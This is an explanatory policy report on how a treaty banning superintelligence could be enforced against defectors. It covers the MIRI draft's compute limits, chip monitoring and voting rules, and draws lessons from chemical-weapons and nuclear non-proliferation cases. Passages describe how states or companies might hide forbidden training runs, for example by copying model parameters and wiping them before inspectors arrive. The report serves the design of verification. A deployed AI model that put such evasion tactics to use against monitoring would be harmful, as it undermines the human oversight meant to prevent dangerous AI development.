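# Enforcing a Superintelligence Treaty Against a Defector: Verification, Chip Monitoring and Political Will

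## What would a superintelligence treaty forbid, and who would count as a defector?

Under a superintelligence treaty, states would promise not to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and to stop anyone on their territory from building it. Researchers have written several drafts, but no such treaty is in force, and as of the end of November 2026 no governments were formally negotiating one. Bills in the United States and Britain would ban superintelligence domestically (Perrigo, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, 2026). Washington and Beijing have agreed to hold talks on the subject, but without any means of verification or enforcement, according to *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (War on the Rocks, 2026). In November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for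 something broader than a ban, asking member states to set up a framework for managing AI risks by 2027 (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*).

The case for a treaty starts with the alignment problem. An AI system's behavior emerges from an automated process instead of being written line by line, and nobody yet knows how to make sure the system pursues the goals its makers intended. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that companies are not on track to solve this problem before somebody builds a superintelligence, and that failure could plausibly end in human extinction. They also think no country can prevent this alone, because they estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around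 six months. Many in the field share the worry. In a 2023 survey the paper cites, 38% of respondents from the main AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task.

Many people reject the idea, including some who share the worry. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote on November 30, 2026 that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". In the passage that Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes, he argues that authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first, that AI brings great benefits and that developers can build it safely if they slow down. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed industry-wide limits that would change as safeguards improve, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence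 to preserve human control* (2026). President Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports. Scher and his co-authors themselves acknowledge that their treaty would give up useful AI capabilities, surrender the American lead, expose some secrets to inspectors and hand governments a few tools that they could abuse.

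### Training, inference and FLOP

A modern AI model consists of numbers called parameters, often hundreds of billions of them. During training, chips process huge amounts of data and adjust the parameters a little at a time to improve the model's output. Developers begin with pre-training on general data, then adapt the model to particular kinds of work in post-training. Using the finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program, is called inference.

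Treaty designers care about the difference between training a model and running it because training comes first. A government that prevents a dangerous training run doesn't have to watch every set of chips on which somebody might run a copy of the model.

The usual measure of a training run's size is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or individual arithmetic steps, it takes. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. The Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can perform 989 trillion half-precision operations per second. The drafts use it as a unit of computing capacity, so chips from any manufacturer with the combined capacity of ten H100s count as ten "H100-equivalents". Developers install such chips by the thousand in data centers, buildings with the power, cooling and fast networking that let many chips work on one job.

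Sixteen H100s running at top speed for a week perform just under 10^22 operations. Reaching 10^24 would take the same sixteen chips about two years, or a thousand of them about twelve days. Real training runs fall well short of a chip's top speed, so realistic times are about twice as long.

### The MIRI draft

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization in Berkeley, California, published the most detailed treaty text so far. It has fifteen articles and a commentary, and is meant as an example of what governments might sign. It is the working example here and is called "the MIRI draft".

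The draft treaty defines superintelligence (ASI) more narrowly than everyday usage does, as any AI so superhuman in its thinking that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Scher and colleagues know that this definition is useless as a test for inspectors, because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, and finding out afterwards is too late. The draft therefore presumes that anyone who develops AI beyond the treaty's limits without authorization is aiming at superintelligence.

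Under that presumption, accusers need only prove that a government exceeded a numerical limit to show that it defected, whatever it intended. A ministry that secretly trained a model over the limit for drug discovery would be in breach, just like one that wanted a superintelligence. The drug-discovery ministry could, however, have asked for an exemption, which the draft allows for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

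The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to report the run beforehand, open its code and data to review, use only techniques from an approved list and get written permission from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs would need no permission. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many were free to download, so no treaty could recall them. To stop people from substantially improving these models, the draft bans post-training above 10^23 FLOP.

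Scher and colleagues call their thresholds, including the one at 10^24 FLOP, guesses, and say that nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous. They deliberately set this threshold below the computation used to train the leading models of the day. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used about three times as much, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft cites an estimate of about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP, ten times the threshold, by 2025. The gap is a safety margin that shrinks as algorithms improve. On the historical trend that Scher and colleagues use, the computation needed for a given level of capability falls to a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, a tenfold margin lasts about two years. In a little over four years, a training run of 10^22 FLOP, small enough to need no permission, would produce a model as capable as one trained with 10^24 FLOP now.

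This is why the draft restricts research as well as computing, which is probably its most controversial feature. The restrictions would cover work that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for spreading training across scattered sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. An international office would classify such research as either "controlled", meaning allowed under monitoring, or "prohibited". Research on narrow applications such as medical diagnosis would remain unrestricted.

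Inference on existing models would also stay legal in monitored facilities, but this part of the draft is dated. The draft said in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence, and warned that a treaty would need much more intrusive controls once models could do a good share of AI research. By November 2026, according to Common Dreams, Amodei was proposing a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a powerful new model to build its successor, which implies that such use is close or already happening.

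An Executive Council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its only members at the start. It would act by consensus, and either country could veto the decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, the expert agency that would coordinate monitoring and adjust the thresholds. In an emergency, the head of that agency could tighten a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Another version of the text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same limits on training but a council of fifteen, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. That council would decide by majority vote.

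Miotti's older proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also sets its ban at 10^24 FLOP, and it starts regulation at 10^21. It goes further than the MIRI draft by forbidding human-level AI as well as superintelligence, and by forbidding states to possess or use systems above the cap as well as develop them. Read literally, it would have outlawed GPT-4, which was already on the market, whereas the MIRI draft is more lenient about existing systems. Miotti's treaty is also far less specific about who checks compliance. States promise to negotiate an agency later and to report suspects to the Security Council in the meantime.

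### Four kinds of defector

A defector here is any state or other actor that does what the treaty forbids. Four kinds of defector are worth distinguishing because they differ in what they have to hide and to lose.

The first kind of defector is a party that signs the treaty, declares its data centers and lets inspectors in, but cheats in secret. It could keep undeclared chips on a military base, or do forbidden training in a declared building and disguise it as other work. Research is the easiest activity to conceal. Scher and colleagues expect a determined intelligence service to notice a large project with many researchers and chips, but they concede that work on an alternative route to machine intelligence might take only a few people and ordinary hardware. The party's own scientists may also inform on it, perhaps because the project frightens them. A secret cheat has a lot to lose, since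 the draft lets only members own large stocks of AI chips, but no penalty applies until someone discovers the violation.

A party that breaks out openly, by expelling inspectors or withdrawing, relies on speed. The draft lets a state withdraw on a year's notice if it gives up its large chip clusters; a state that leaves and keeps them is in much the same position as one that openly breaks the treaty. Other states then know whom to pressure and roughly where the chips are, but the defector can still hide how far its AI has advanced, which is what they most want to know. They can respond with anything from sanctions to military attack, though the defector presumably expected that when it made its choice. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept developing nuclear weapons under UN sanctions.

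A state that never joined the treaty has broken no promise, owes nobody a declaration, and can hide almost anything that satellites and spies do not detect. Its weak point is supply, because members would not sell it AI chips or the machines that make them, though it might still rent computing time in a member's monitored data centers. Outsiders matter more than their present size suggests. Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States and China bound only each other, the next closest developer would overtake their frozen frontier, likely within a couple of years. Since an outsider has consented to nothing, Scher and colleagues justify force against it as self-defense under the UN Charter, which is far easier to dispute than a justification based on a treaty violation.

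A company or private group might also act without its government. A small operation is easier to hide, but it would still need expensive hardware. Sixteen H100 chips cost around $500,000 in 2025. At that price, a thousand of them, enough to pass 10^24 FLOP within a month, would cost about $31 million, not including a building or electricity. Many companies could afford that, but few groups of hobbyists could. Miotti, now head of the campaign group ControlAI, warned in Persuasion in June 2026 that better algorithms and chips could eventually bring the task within reach of terrorists. For now, a company or private group is the easiest defector to stop once found, because its own government can send the police. Stopping it is harder when its work crosses borders. Scher and colleagues describe a company in one country whose employee in a second operates chips in a third, and their draft makes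 each of the three states responsible for its part.

These cases overlap. A government that deliberately ignores an illegal training run by a national champion is cheating in secret, and it can claim it didn't know.

### Detecting, deciding, responding

Enforcing the treaty against any of them takes three steps: finding evidence of forbidden work, deciding that the evidence amounts to a violation, and stopping the work before it succeeds.

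Stopping a defector requires all three steps to succeed, so their probabilities multiply. If each had an 80% chance of succeeding once the previous one had (the figure is only an illustration), the treaty would stop a defector 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, of the time. A superb detection system is therefore of little use if governments then argue for a year. The weakest step also varies by case. Detection is the hard part when the cheating is secret, while an open breakout is already visible, so stopping it depends on the response.

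Deciding whether a state has broken the treaty gets the least attention, and in the MIRI draft it may be the most fragile of the three. Numerical limits help because whether a training run exceeded 10^24 FLOP is a factual question. But the early evidence would more likely be a building with an unexplained power supply, or the word of one defecting engineer. The council could order an inspection only by consensus, and the draft's voting rules make no exception for a member under suspicion, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself. *If Anyone Builds It* proposes a fifteen-seat council that could outvote either country, but this would require two great powers to submit to a majority. Scher and colleagues instead have the two countries run their own verification in parallel, with full access to the agency's data, and accept that no agreement can keep a state from acting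 when it believes its security is at stake. In the most important case, an accusation between these two countries, each would therefore judge the other on evidence it may be unwilling to share.

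## What happened when a member of the chemical weapons treaty cheated?

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, lets its members judge a suspected member without that country's agreement, and they have had to do so. Its 193 members promise never to develop, make, stockpile or use chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an agency in The Hague, checks compliance through inspectors in its Technical Secretariat. An Executive Council of 41 rotating members supervises the Secretariat, and a Conference of all the members meets every year and has final authority. Both bodies try for consensus but can decide important matters by a two-thirds majority, so no country has a veto. Under that rule, the members of a superintelligence treaty could find the United States or China in violation, which the council in the MIRI draft could not do.

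### The Convention's procedure for suspects

A new member has 30 days to declare its chemical weapons, the plants that made them and the places where it keeps them. Inspectors then visit the declared sites, count what is there and watch the weapons being destroyed. They also make routine visits to civilian chemical plants, because many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary uses. These inspections check what a government has chosen to declare, so a warehouse it leaves off the list is never scheduled for a visit.

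A member that suspects another of hiding something can ask for an explanation, directly or through the Council. If doubts remain 60 days after a request to the Council, it can ask for a special session of the Conference. It can also skip these steps and request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any place on the suspect's territory, declared or not.

The voting rule for challenge inspections is unusual. *The CWC challenge inspection scheme*, an article in the Michigan Journal of International Law, explains that a member state, not the OPCW, requests the inspection, which must go ahead unless three quarters of the Council vote to reject it. The Council has 41 members, so blocking an inspection takes 31 votes within twelve hours, and the inspection goes ahead if at least eleven members decline to vote against it. The accused state has no vote.

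The host can still protect some of its secrets. Under a procedure called managed access, it can cover sensitive equipment, switch off computers and negotiate which rooms the inspectors see. It can also keep the inspectors at the edge of the site, where they watch the exits, for up to 108 hours after they land in the country. That is not long to clean out a nerve-agent plant, but an AI developer could copy a model's parameters elsewhere and wipe the originals in far less time. Moving the chips would be much harder.

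The OPCW has a separate procedure for alleged attacks. It can send investigators in under 24 hours, according to the International Peace Institute (2017), to establish whether anyone used chemical weapons and, in some cases, whether a particular member did.

If a violation comes to light, the Council can first set a deadline for the offender to correct it. Under Article XII, the Conference can then suspend some of the offender's rights as a member, recommend that other members take collective measures such as sanctions, or, in especially grave cases, refer the matter to the UN General Assembly and Security Council. The OPCW itself cannot impose sanctions or authorize force. No single country can veto inspections or findings under the Convention, but any penalty that binds every country needs the approval of the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto it.

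### The inspection nobody has requested

No member has ever requested a challenge inspection. In the Convention's first five years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it, which Iran denied, but never asked for inspectors. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020), a student law note, is subtitled "Venturing into Uncharted Territory".

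Scholars and former officials have given several reasons why no member has ever requested a challenge inspection of another. The accuser has to name a place and explain its concern, which may reveal an intelligence source. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the suspect moved the evidence, the accuser looks foolish and the suspect can claim that the OPCW has cleared it. The suspect may also retaliate by requesting an inspection of the accuser's military laboratories. Governments that want an explanation often prefer to ask for it privately, and those that want to embarrass a rival can accuse it in public without risking a test of the claim. A first request would also look more hostile the longer the procedure goes unused.

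Most of these reasons would apply to a superintelligence treaty, and a right to inspect anywhere deters cheating only if countries expect somebody to use it. Retaliation might matter even more, since the United States and China both have data centers doing military or commercially valuable work that they would hate to show each other.

In Syria, though, the lack of a challenge inspection was probably not the main problem. When Syria joined, the OPCW Council gave inspectors the right to visit any site that a member identified as part of the Syrian chemical weapons programme, unless the OPCW's Director-General thought the visit unwarranted. Governments with a tip about a hidden depot could therefore seek something close to a challenge inspection without formally requesting one.

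### Syria, 2013 to 2021

On August 21, 2013, during Syria's civil war, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus. They killed between 1,144 and 1,466 people, depending on the count, according to Arab News in *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014*. UN investigators confirmed the use of sarin within weeks, but their mandate did not include naming the culprit. Their primary task was to examine the allegations of use, "not to find a perpetrator", one of the investigators recalls in *Lessons from Weapons Inspections in Iraq and Syria*.

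President Bashar al-Assad's government denied responsibility but joined the Convention on September 14 to avoid airstrikes, as Associated Press' *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) recounts. The United States had threatened the strikes, and Russia, Assad's ally, helped broker the deal. On September 27 the Security Council made the deal binding in resolution 2118. The Council also promised measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers sanctions and military force, if Syria did not comply. These measures would need another vote, so Russia could still block them.

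At first the deal worked well. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries shipped out in 2014, during the civil war, and destroyed. Inspectors also verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria had declared.

From 2014 onwards, the inspectors raised 26 problems with Syria's declaration, such as agents and munitions that Syria couldn't account for. By May 2026 they had resolved seven, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). The other 19 involved "large quantities of potentially undeclared and/or unverified" agents and munitions.

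The attacks also continued, some with sarin and many with chlorine. Destroying Syria's declared stockpile could not take chlorine away from its army, because chlorine is an ordinary industrial chemical. The Convention bans its use as a weapon but allows ownership for legitimate purposes, much as a superintelligence treaty would have to allow AI chips for legal work.

In August 2015 the Security Council set up a UN-OPCW team, the Joint Investigative Mechanism, with the power to name those responsible. The team blamed the Syrian government for several chlorine attacks and the Islamic State group for sulfur mustard attacks. In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions based on its findings. In October 2017 the team concluded that the government had also carried out that April's sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia disputed the team's methods and vetoed the renewal of its mandate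 in October and November, and the team shut down.

Other governments then moved the job to the OPCW, where no country has a veto. On June 27, 2018, a special session of its Conference voted 82 to 24 to have the organization identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. In April 2020, its new Investigation and Identification Team reported that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. This was the first time the OPCW Secretariat had formally charged a member with using chemical weapons, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*.

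On July 9, 2020, the Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind the Ltamenah attacks, declare its remaining weapons and resolve the open questions about its declaration. Syria did none of these by the deadline. On April 21, 2021, the Conference suspended Syria's right to vote and some of its other privileges, by 87 votes to 15 with 34 abstentions. Russia, China and Iran voted against the suspension, Asharq Al-Awsat reported.

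The first penalty under the Convention came four years and a month after the Ltamenah attacks. About three of those years passed before investigators issued their finding, partly because members first had to create the team. The penalty was mild. Syria lost its vote in an organization whose findings it already rejected, and it remained bound by the treaty.

Military force came faster. Within three days of the Khan Shaykhun attack in April 2017, the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the airbase it held responsible. A year later, after a gas cylinder dropped on Douma killed about 43 people, the United States, Britain and France struck three sites within a week. The Security Council authorized neither strike, and both came before the OPCW had named a culprit. The Douma attack shows that the first strike did not deter Assad for long. Reports of chemical attacks became much rarer after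 the second, but by then the government had retaken the suburbs around Damascus and had less reason to use gas there, so it is hard to know how much the strikes contributed to the decline.

### What inspectors found after Assad fell

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government let the inspectors in. Syria had declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons. The OPCW now has information suggesting that more than 100 others may have been involved. By May 2026 its teams had visited more than 20 of these and thought at least four could be sites Syria should have declared.

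The biggest discovery came that month, when inspectors and Syrian teams found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several sites. The Syrian mission to the OPCW reported 54 bombs like those dropped on Ltamenah in 2017 and 25 surface-to-surface munitions like those fired at Ghouta in 2013, according to Arab 48's *سورية* (2026). Syrian officials also described ingredients for sarin, equipment for mixing it, and hexamine, a stabilizer that Assad's forces are known to have used in making it, according to The National's *Syria finds remnants of Assad's chemical weapons* (2026). The OPCW has confirmed the find in general terms, but the counts come from Syria.

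In June the new government corrected the old declaration, adding a production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, empty munitions and two storage facilities. Al-Monitor's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the Security Council about these additions. Assad's government had kept the production facility secret for more than eleven years, through a disarmament operation, a decade of questions from specialists and two rounds of airstrikes. It had also claimed repeatedly that it had no active chemical weapons programme after 2014.

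How much else Syria hid is still unknown. In August 2026 inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, the first chemical munitions destroyed in Syria under inspection since 2014, but Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy* points out that these were unfilled. The tonnage of poison found so far looks small beside the 1,300 tonnes that Syria gave up. But samples from rotting, buried barrels have contained chemical warfare agents, and 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo after Syria reported them to the OPCW. Inspectors were still identifying suspicious equipment in early November. France's delegate told the Security Council in June that the find was "only just beginning to reveal" the hidden programme, according to UN News' *Syria*. Russia's delegate replied that the OPCW had "long ago compromised itself".

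These discoveries came more from the new government's cooperation than from better sensors. It had handed over more than 100,000 documents by October, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*, and it helped inspectors reach the sites and interview the programme's former experts. A government that still wanted to keep its programme secret would be unlikely to give that kind of help. The work is still slow because of land mines, damaged buildings and records that Assad's officials hid or destroyed. Syria also complains that Israeli airstrikes have forced inspectors to cancel visits.

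On July 9, 2026, the OPCW Council restored Syria's rights by consensus. Members had changed the rules in November 2025 so that the Council could take partial progress into account, and in May 2026 the OPCW reported that Syria had still not completed any of the measures demanded in 2020. Restoring its rights was a sensible way to treat a cooperative new government. But the suspension never got Assad to comply, and Syria began to cooperate because he lost a war.

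### Ukraine and a more powerful suspect

Syria was a weak state protected by a strong one, Russia, which is itself accused of using chemical weapons in Ukraine. In May 2024 the US State Department accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, against Ukrainian troops, and of using riot-control agents to drive them out of their positions. The Convention lets police use tear gas but forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare. In July 2025 Dutch and German intelligence services said Russia's use of such chemicals was widespread and growing, and the Dutch linked at least three Ukrainian deaths to it. Russia denies using chemical weapons and accuses Ukraine of doing so.

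The OPCW has been much more cautious. In May 2024 it said that neither side had given it enough evidence to substantiate its claims. Later that year, and again in 2025, it reported finding CS, a common tear gas, in samples from the Ukrainian front line. It did not say who had used the gas, because Ukraine had asked for technical assistance and such missions have no mandate to assign blame. The attribution team that members created in 2018 covers only Syria, although the same decision allows the OPCW to help any member identify the perpetrators of an attack on its own territory.

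Western governments have therefore mostly acted on their own conclusions. The United States, Britain and the European Union have put sanctions on Russian military units and officials, and in November 2023 Russia failed for the first time to win re-election to the OPCW's Executive Council. The United States also says that Russia keeps an undeclared chemical weapons programme, but it has not requested a challenge inspection, which exists for this kind of suspicion. Russia could hardly get the 31 votes needed to block an inspection, but it could refuse to admit the inspectors. Its accusers would then have proof that a nuclear power had breached the treaty, and little idea how to respond.

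Majority voting can also alienate the members who lose. China Daily (2025) reported that China's delegation complained in November 2025 of "a growing tendency toward politicization and division" at the OPCW and said that members call for votes too readily. China has obvious reasons to dislike votes it loses, but a superintelligence treaty would need China as a member, and it might object in the same way to a council that could outvote it.

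### Did detection fail, or did the response?

Inspectors did well at detecting attacks, which leave victims, craters and residues. A secret training run need not leave any of these. From 2014 on, the inspectors also correctly judged that Syria's declaration was incomplete, but for a decade they could not find out what weapons Assad's government was hiding or where.

Better detection might have saved lives. Inspectors who find an illegal bomb can have it destroyed, and some of the bombs found in 2026 match the type that hit Ltamenah. If inspectors had found a depot of such bombs in 2015, Assad might have had fewer to drop in 2017.

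The failures to respond were worse because they persisted even when the evidence was good. The joint investigators found the Syrian government responsible for chemical attacks, but Russia vetoed sanctions and then vetoed the renewal of the investigators' mandate. More proof would probably not have changed Russia's vote. The OPCW got around the veto on attribution by having its own staff identify the attackers, but it had no similar way around the veto on punishment.

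A much more optimistic reading of this history is that the Convention rid the world of almost an entire class of weapons, and that one rogue government shouldn't distract from that. Eight countries declared a total of about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and the United States destroyed the last of it in July 2023. Syria's declared chemicals made up less than 2% of the total.

The achievement is real, but it reflects countries' willingness to disarm more than it reflects enforcement. The United States and Russia owned over nine tenths of the declared tonnage, and both had decided that their aging stocks weren't worth the trouble of keeping. The total also excludes any weapons that members concealed or that belonged to countries that never joined, such as North Korea and Egypt. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its whole declared stock. Less than six months later,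 somebody poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England with a type of nerve agent developed by Soviet scientists. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it.

Syria itself is the better evidence for the optimists. Without the 2013 deal, Assad would have fought the rest of the war with up to 1,300 more tonnes of chemicals, and the Islamic State group might have captured some of them. The later attacks were terrible, but none killed as many people as the one on Ghouta. The threat of force, along with Russian pressure on its ally, removed most of a hostile government's arsenal within a year, more than the Convention's own penalties ever achieved.

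Partial disarmament is useful with chemical weapons, because an army with a tenth of the sarin can kill fewer people, but it would be much less useful under a superintelligence treaty. If Scher and colleagues are right about the danger, a defector that surrendered 95% of its chips and built a superintelligence with the rest would have defeated the treaty completely.

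## What happened when countries broke their nuclear commitments?

Nuclear inspectors also have to worry about the last few percent of a country's nuclear material, because a bomb needs only a few kilograms of plutonium. A country can give up nearly all its material and still keep enough to break its promise. The designers of nuclear inspections had to decide how much missing material would matter and how soon inspectors would have to notice it. Iraq, North Korea, Libya and Iran have since tested those standards. All four promised not to build nuclear weapons but hid nuclear work from inspectors. North Korea got the bomb, Iraq and Libya lost their programmes, and Iran's case is still unresolved after two wars.

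The countries made their commitments in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970 and has about 190 members. Five of them (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) may keep nuclear weapons because they had tested one before 1967, but they must negotiate in good faith about disarmament. The rest promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons. A member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests, and the treaty does not require it to give back the technology it acquired as a member.

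### How much material, and how soon?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that members without nuclear weapons keep their promise not to build them. Each must declare its nuclear material. In checks called safeguards, inspectors compare these declarations with their own measurements, seal containers, install cameras and wipe surfaces for traces of nuclear material. In 2025 inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field and checked over 1,400 facilities, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*.

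Bomb makers use either uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235, the kind that sustains an explosion. Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at high speed, which gradually removes the heavier uranium-238. Uranium enriched to 60% has two atoms of uranium-238 left for every three of uranium-235, and weapons-grade uranium, at about 90%, has one for every nine. A country that has reached 60% has therefore done most of the enrichment needed for a weapon. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and a country has to dissolve the used fuel to extract it.

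The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of nuclear material from which someone might be able to make one bomb. It also gives each material a conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn it into finished metal parts. These estimates assume that the state already has the workshops and has built and tested every other part of the bomb. Conversion times guide how often inspectors should visit. The inspection goals below come from the glossary's 2001 edition and apply where the agency has not ruled out a hidden programme.

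| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in chemical compounds | Same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel | Same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

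As the top row shows, a state that diverted bomb-ready metal the day after an inspection could finish the parts about three weeks before the next one. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, thinks the conversion time is realistic, because American scientists seem to have made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. He calls the one-month goal "puzzling" and says even a perfect detector would leave too little time for diplomacy, because IAEA staff could hardly write their report in ten days, let alone get the Security Council to act on it. He also thinks a skilled designer would need only about an eighth of the official quantities, and that inspections happen less often than the goals require because of a shortage of money and resistance from member states.

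Inspectors of AI chips would have the same problem, because a big enough cluster could exceed the MIRI draft's training limit in days. Monthly visits to a large data center would come too late. Inspectors would have to stay on site or rely on continuous monitoring, which the IAEA uses at some sensitive nuclear plants.

If the IAEA thinks a state has broken its safeguards agreement, its director general reports this to the Board of Governors, whose 35 member countries can decide by majority vote, with no veto. The Board can find the state in "non-compliance" and report it to the UN Security Council. Beyond that, the Board can only withhold the IAEA's help and suspend a member's privileges. As with chemical weapons, only the Security Council can impose binding sanctions, and any permanent member can veto them.

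### Iraq

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969, and by the 1980s inspectors were visiting its main nuclear center, Tuwaitha, about twice a year. They checked the declared reactor fuel and found it all there. In other buildings of the same complex, which they had no routine right to enter, Iraqi scientists were working on ways to enrich uranium for a bomb. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also started a rushed plan to make a weapon from the inspected fuel between two inspections.

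Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War exposed its secret nuclear programme. The ceasefire terms of April 1991 gave UN and IAEA inspectors the right to go anywhere, and governments passed them satellite photographs and reports from defectors. In June inspectors photographed trucks carrying enrichment equipment away while Iraqi soldiers fired over the inspectors' heads. The IAEA's Board found Iraq in non-compliance in July 1991, about ten years after the secret work began. Inspectors then spent several years destroying what remained, and by the late 1990s the IAEA saw no sign that Iraq could still make weapons material.

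Iraq's violation changed how the IAEA works. Inspectors had been checking whether a country's declaration was correct, and now they also had to check whether it was complete. In 1997 the IAEA's Board approved a model Additional Protocol, under which a state reports much more, from uranium mines to the manufacture of nuclear equipment, and lets inspectors visit more places at short notice. But the Protocol is voluntary. In data up to mid-2022, Hiroshima for Peace counted 45 countries with full safeguards but no Protocol in force, and for these the IAEA would vouch only for the material they had declared. A superintelligence treaty that let members opt out of searches for undeclared chips would have the same weakness that Iraq exploited.

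Enforcement in Iraq later failed in the opposite way, by targeting a nuclear programme that no longer existed. Inspectors had left in 1998, shortly before American and British airstrikes, and the United States came to believe that Iraq had revived its programme. The inspectors returned in November 2002. On March 7, 2003, IAEA chief Mohamed ElBaradei told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme and that documents about an Iraqi uranium purchase in Niger were fakes. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later, and the war killed well over a hundred thousand people. Their own investigators later concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991. The inspectors had been right, but they had no way to make a powerful government believe them.

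### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not accept safeguards until 1992. It declared that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, producing about 90 grams. But IAEA laboratories analyzed samples from the plant and found evidence of several rounds of separation over several years. American satellite images also showed two sites that looked like hidden waste stores. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a "special inspection" of both sites, its nearest equivalent to a challenge inspection. North Korea refused, and a month later it announced that it would leave the treaty.

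The IAEA Board found North Korea in non-compliance on April 1, 1993, less than a year after inspections began. China opposed sanctions, so the Security Council only called on North Korea to cooperate. In June 1993, after talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the NPT one day before it would have taken effect. The United States considered bombing the reactor in 1994, but instead made a deal that October under which North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors.

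The freeze lasted eight years, with inspectors monitoring it. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, and the deal collapsed. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December and announced on January 10, 2003, that it was leaving the treaty the next day, arguing that it had only one day's notice left to serve. It tested a bomb on October 9, 2006. The first binding UN sanctions over North Korea's nuclear programme came five days after the test, more than thirteen years after the Board's finding.

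Later sanctions on North Korea became some of the harshest in the world, but the country has carried out five more nuclear tests. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that reported on sanctions violations, much as it had ended the joint investigation of chemical attacks in Syria. Perry World House (2026), a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, sees no interest from North Korea in slowing its development of nuclear-capable missiles.

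Critics of the 1994 deal think it rewarded cheating and let North Korea stall. Its defenders reply that without the freeze North Korea could have had dozens of bombs by 2003. They are probably right about the plutonium, since the frozen plants could have made a lot of it. But both sides accept that North Korea still had its fuel, plants and experts when the deal collapsed. To avoid this, the MIRI draft would require a departing member to give up its large chip clusters, though a government that has decided to break out may not hand them over.

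### The smugglers and Libya

A government that wants a bomb usually has to buy something abroad. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, the main exporting countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its members, now 48 governments, agree on lists of nuclear goods and sell them only under safeguards. In the late 1970s, heavy American pressure led France to drop its plans to supply South Korea and Pakistan with plants for extracting plutonium. In 1992, after Iraq was found to have bought much of its equipment from Western companies, the group added to its lists goods with both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses, such as precision machine tools.

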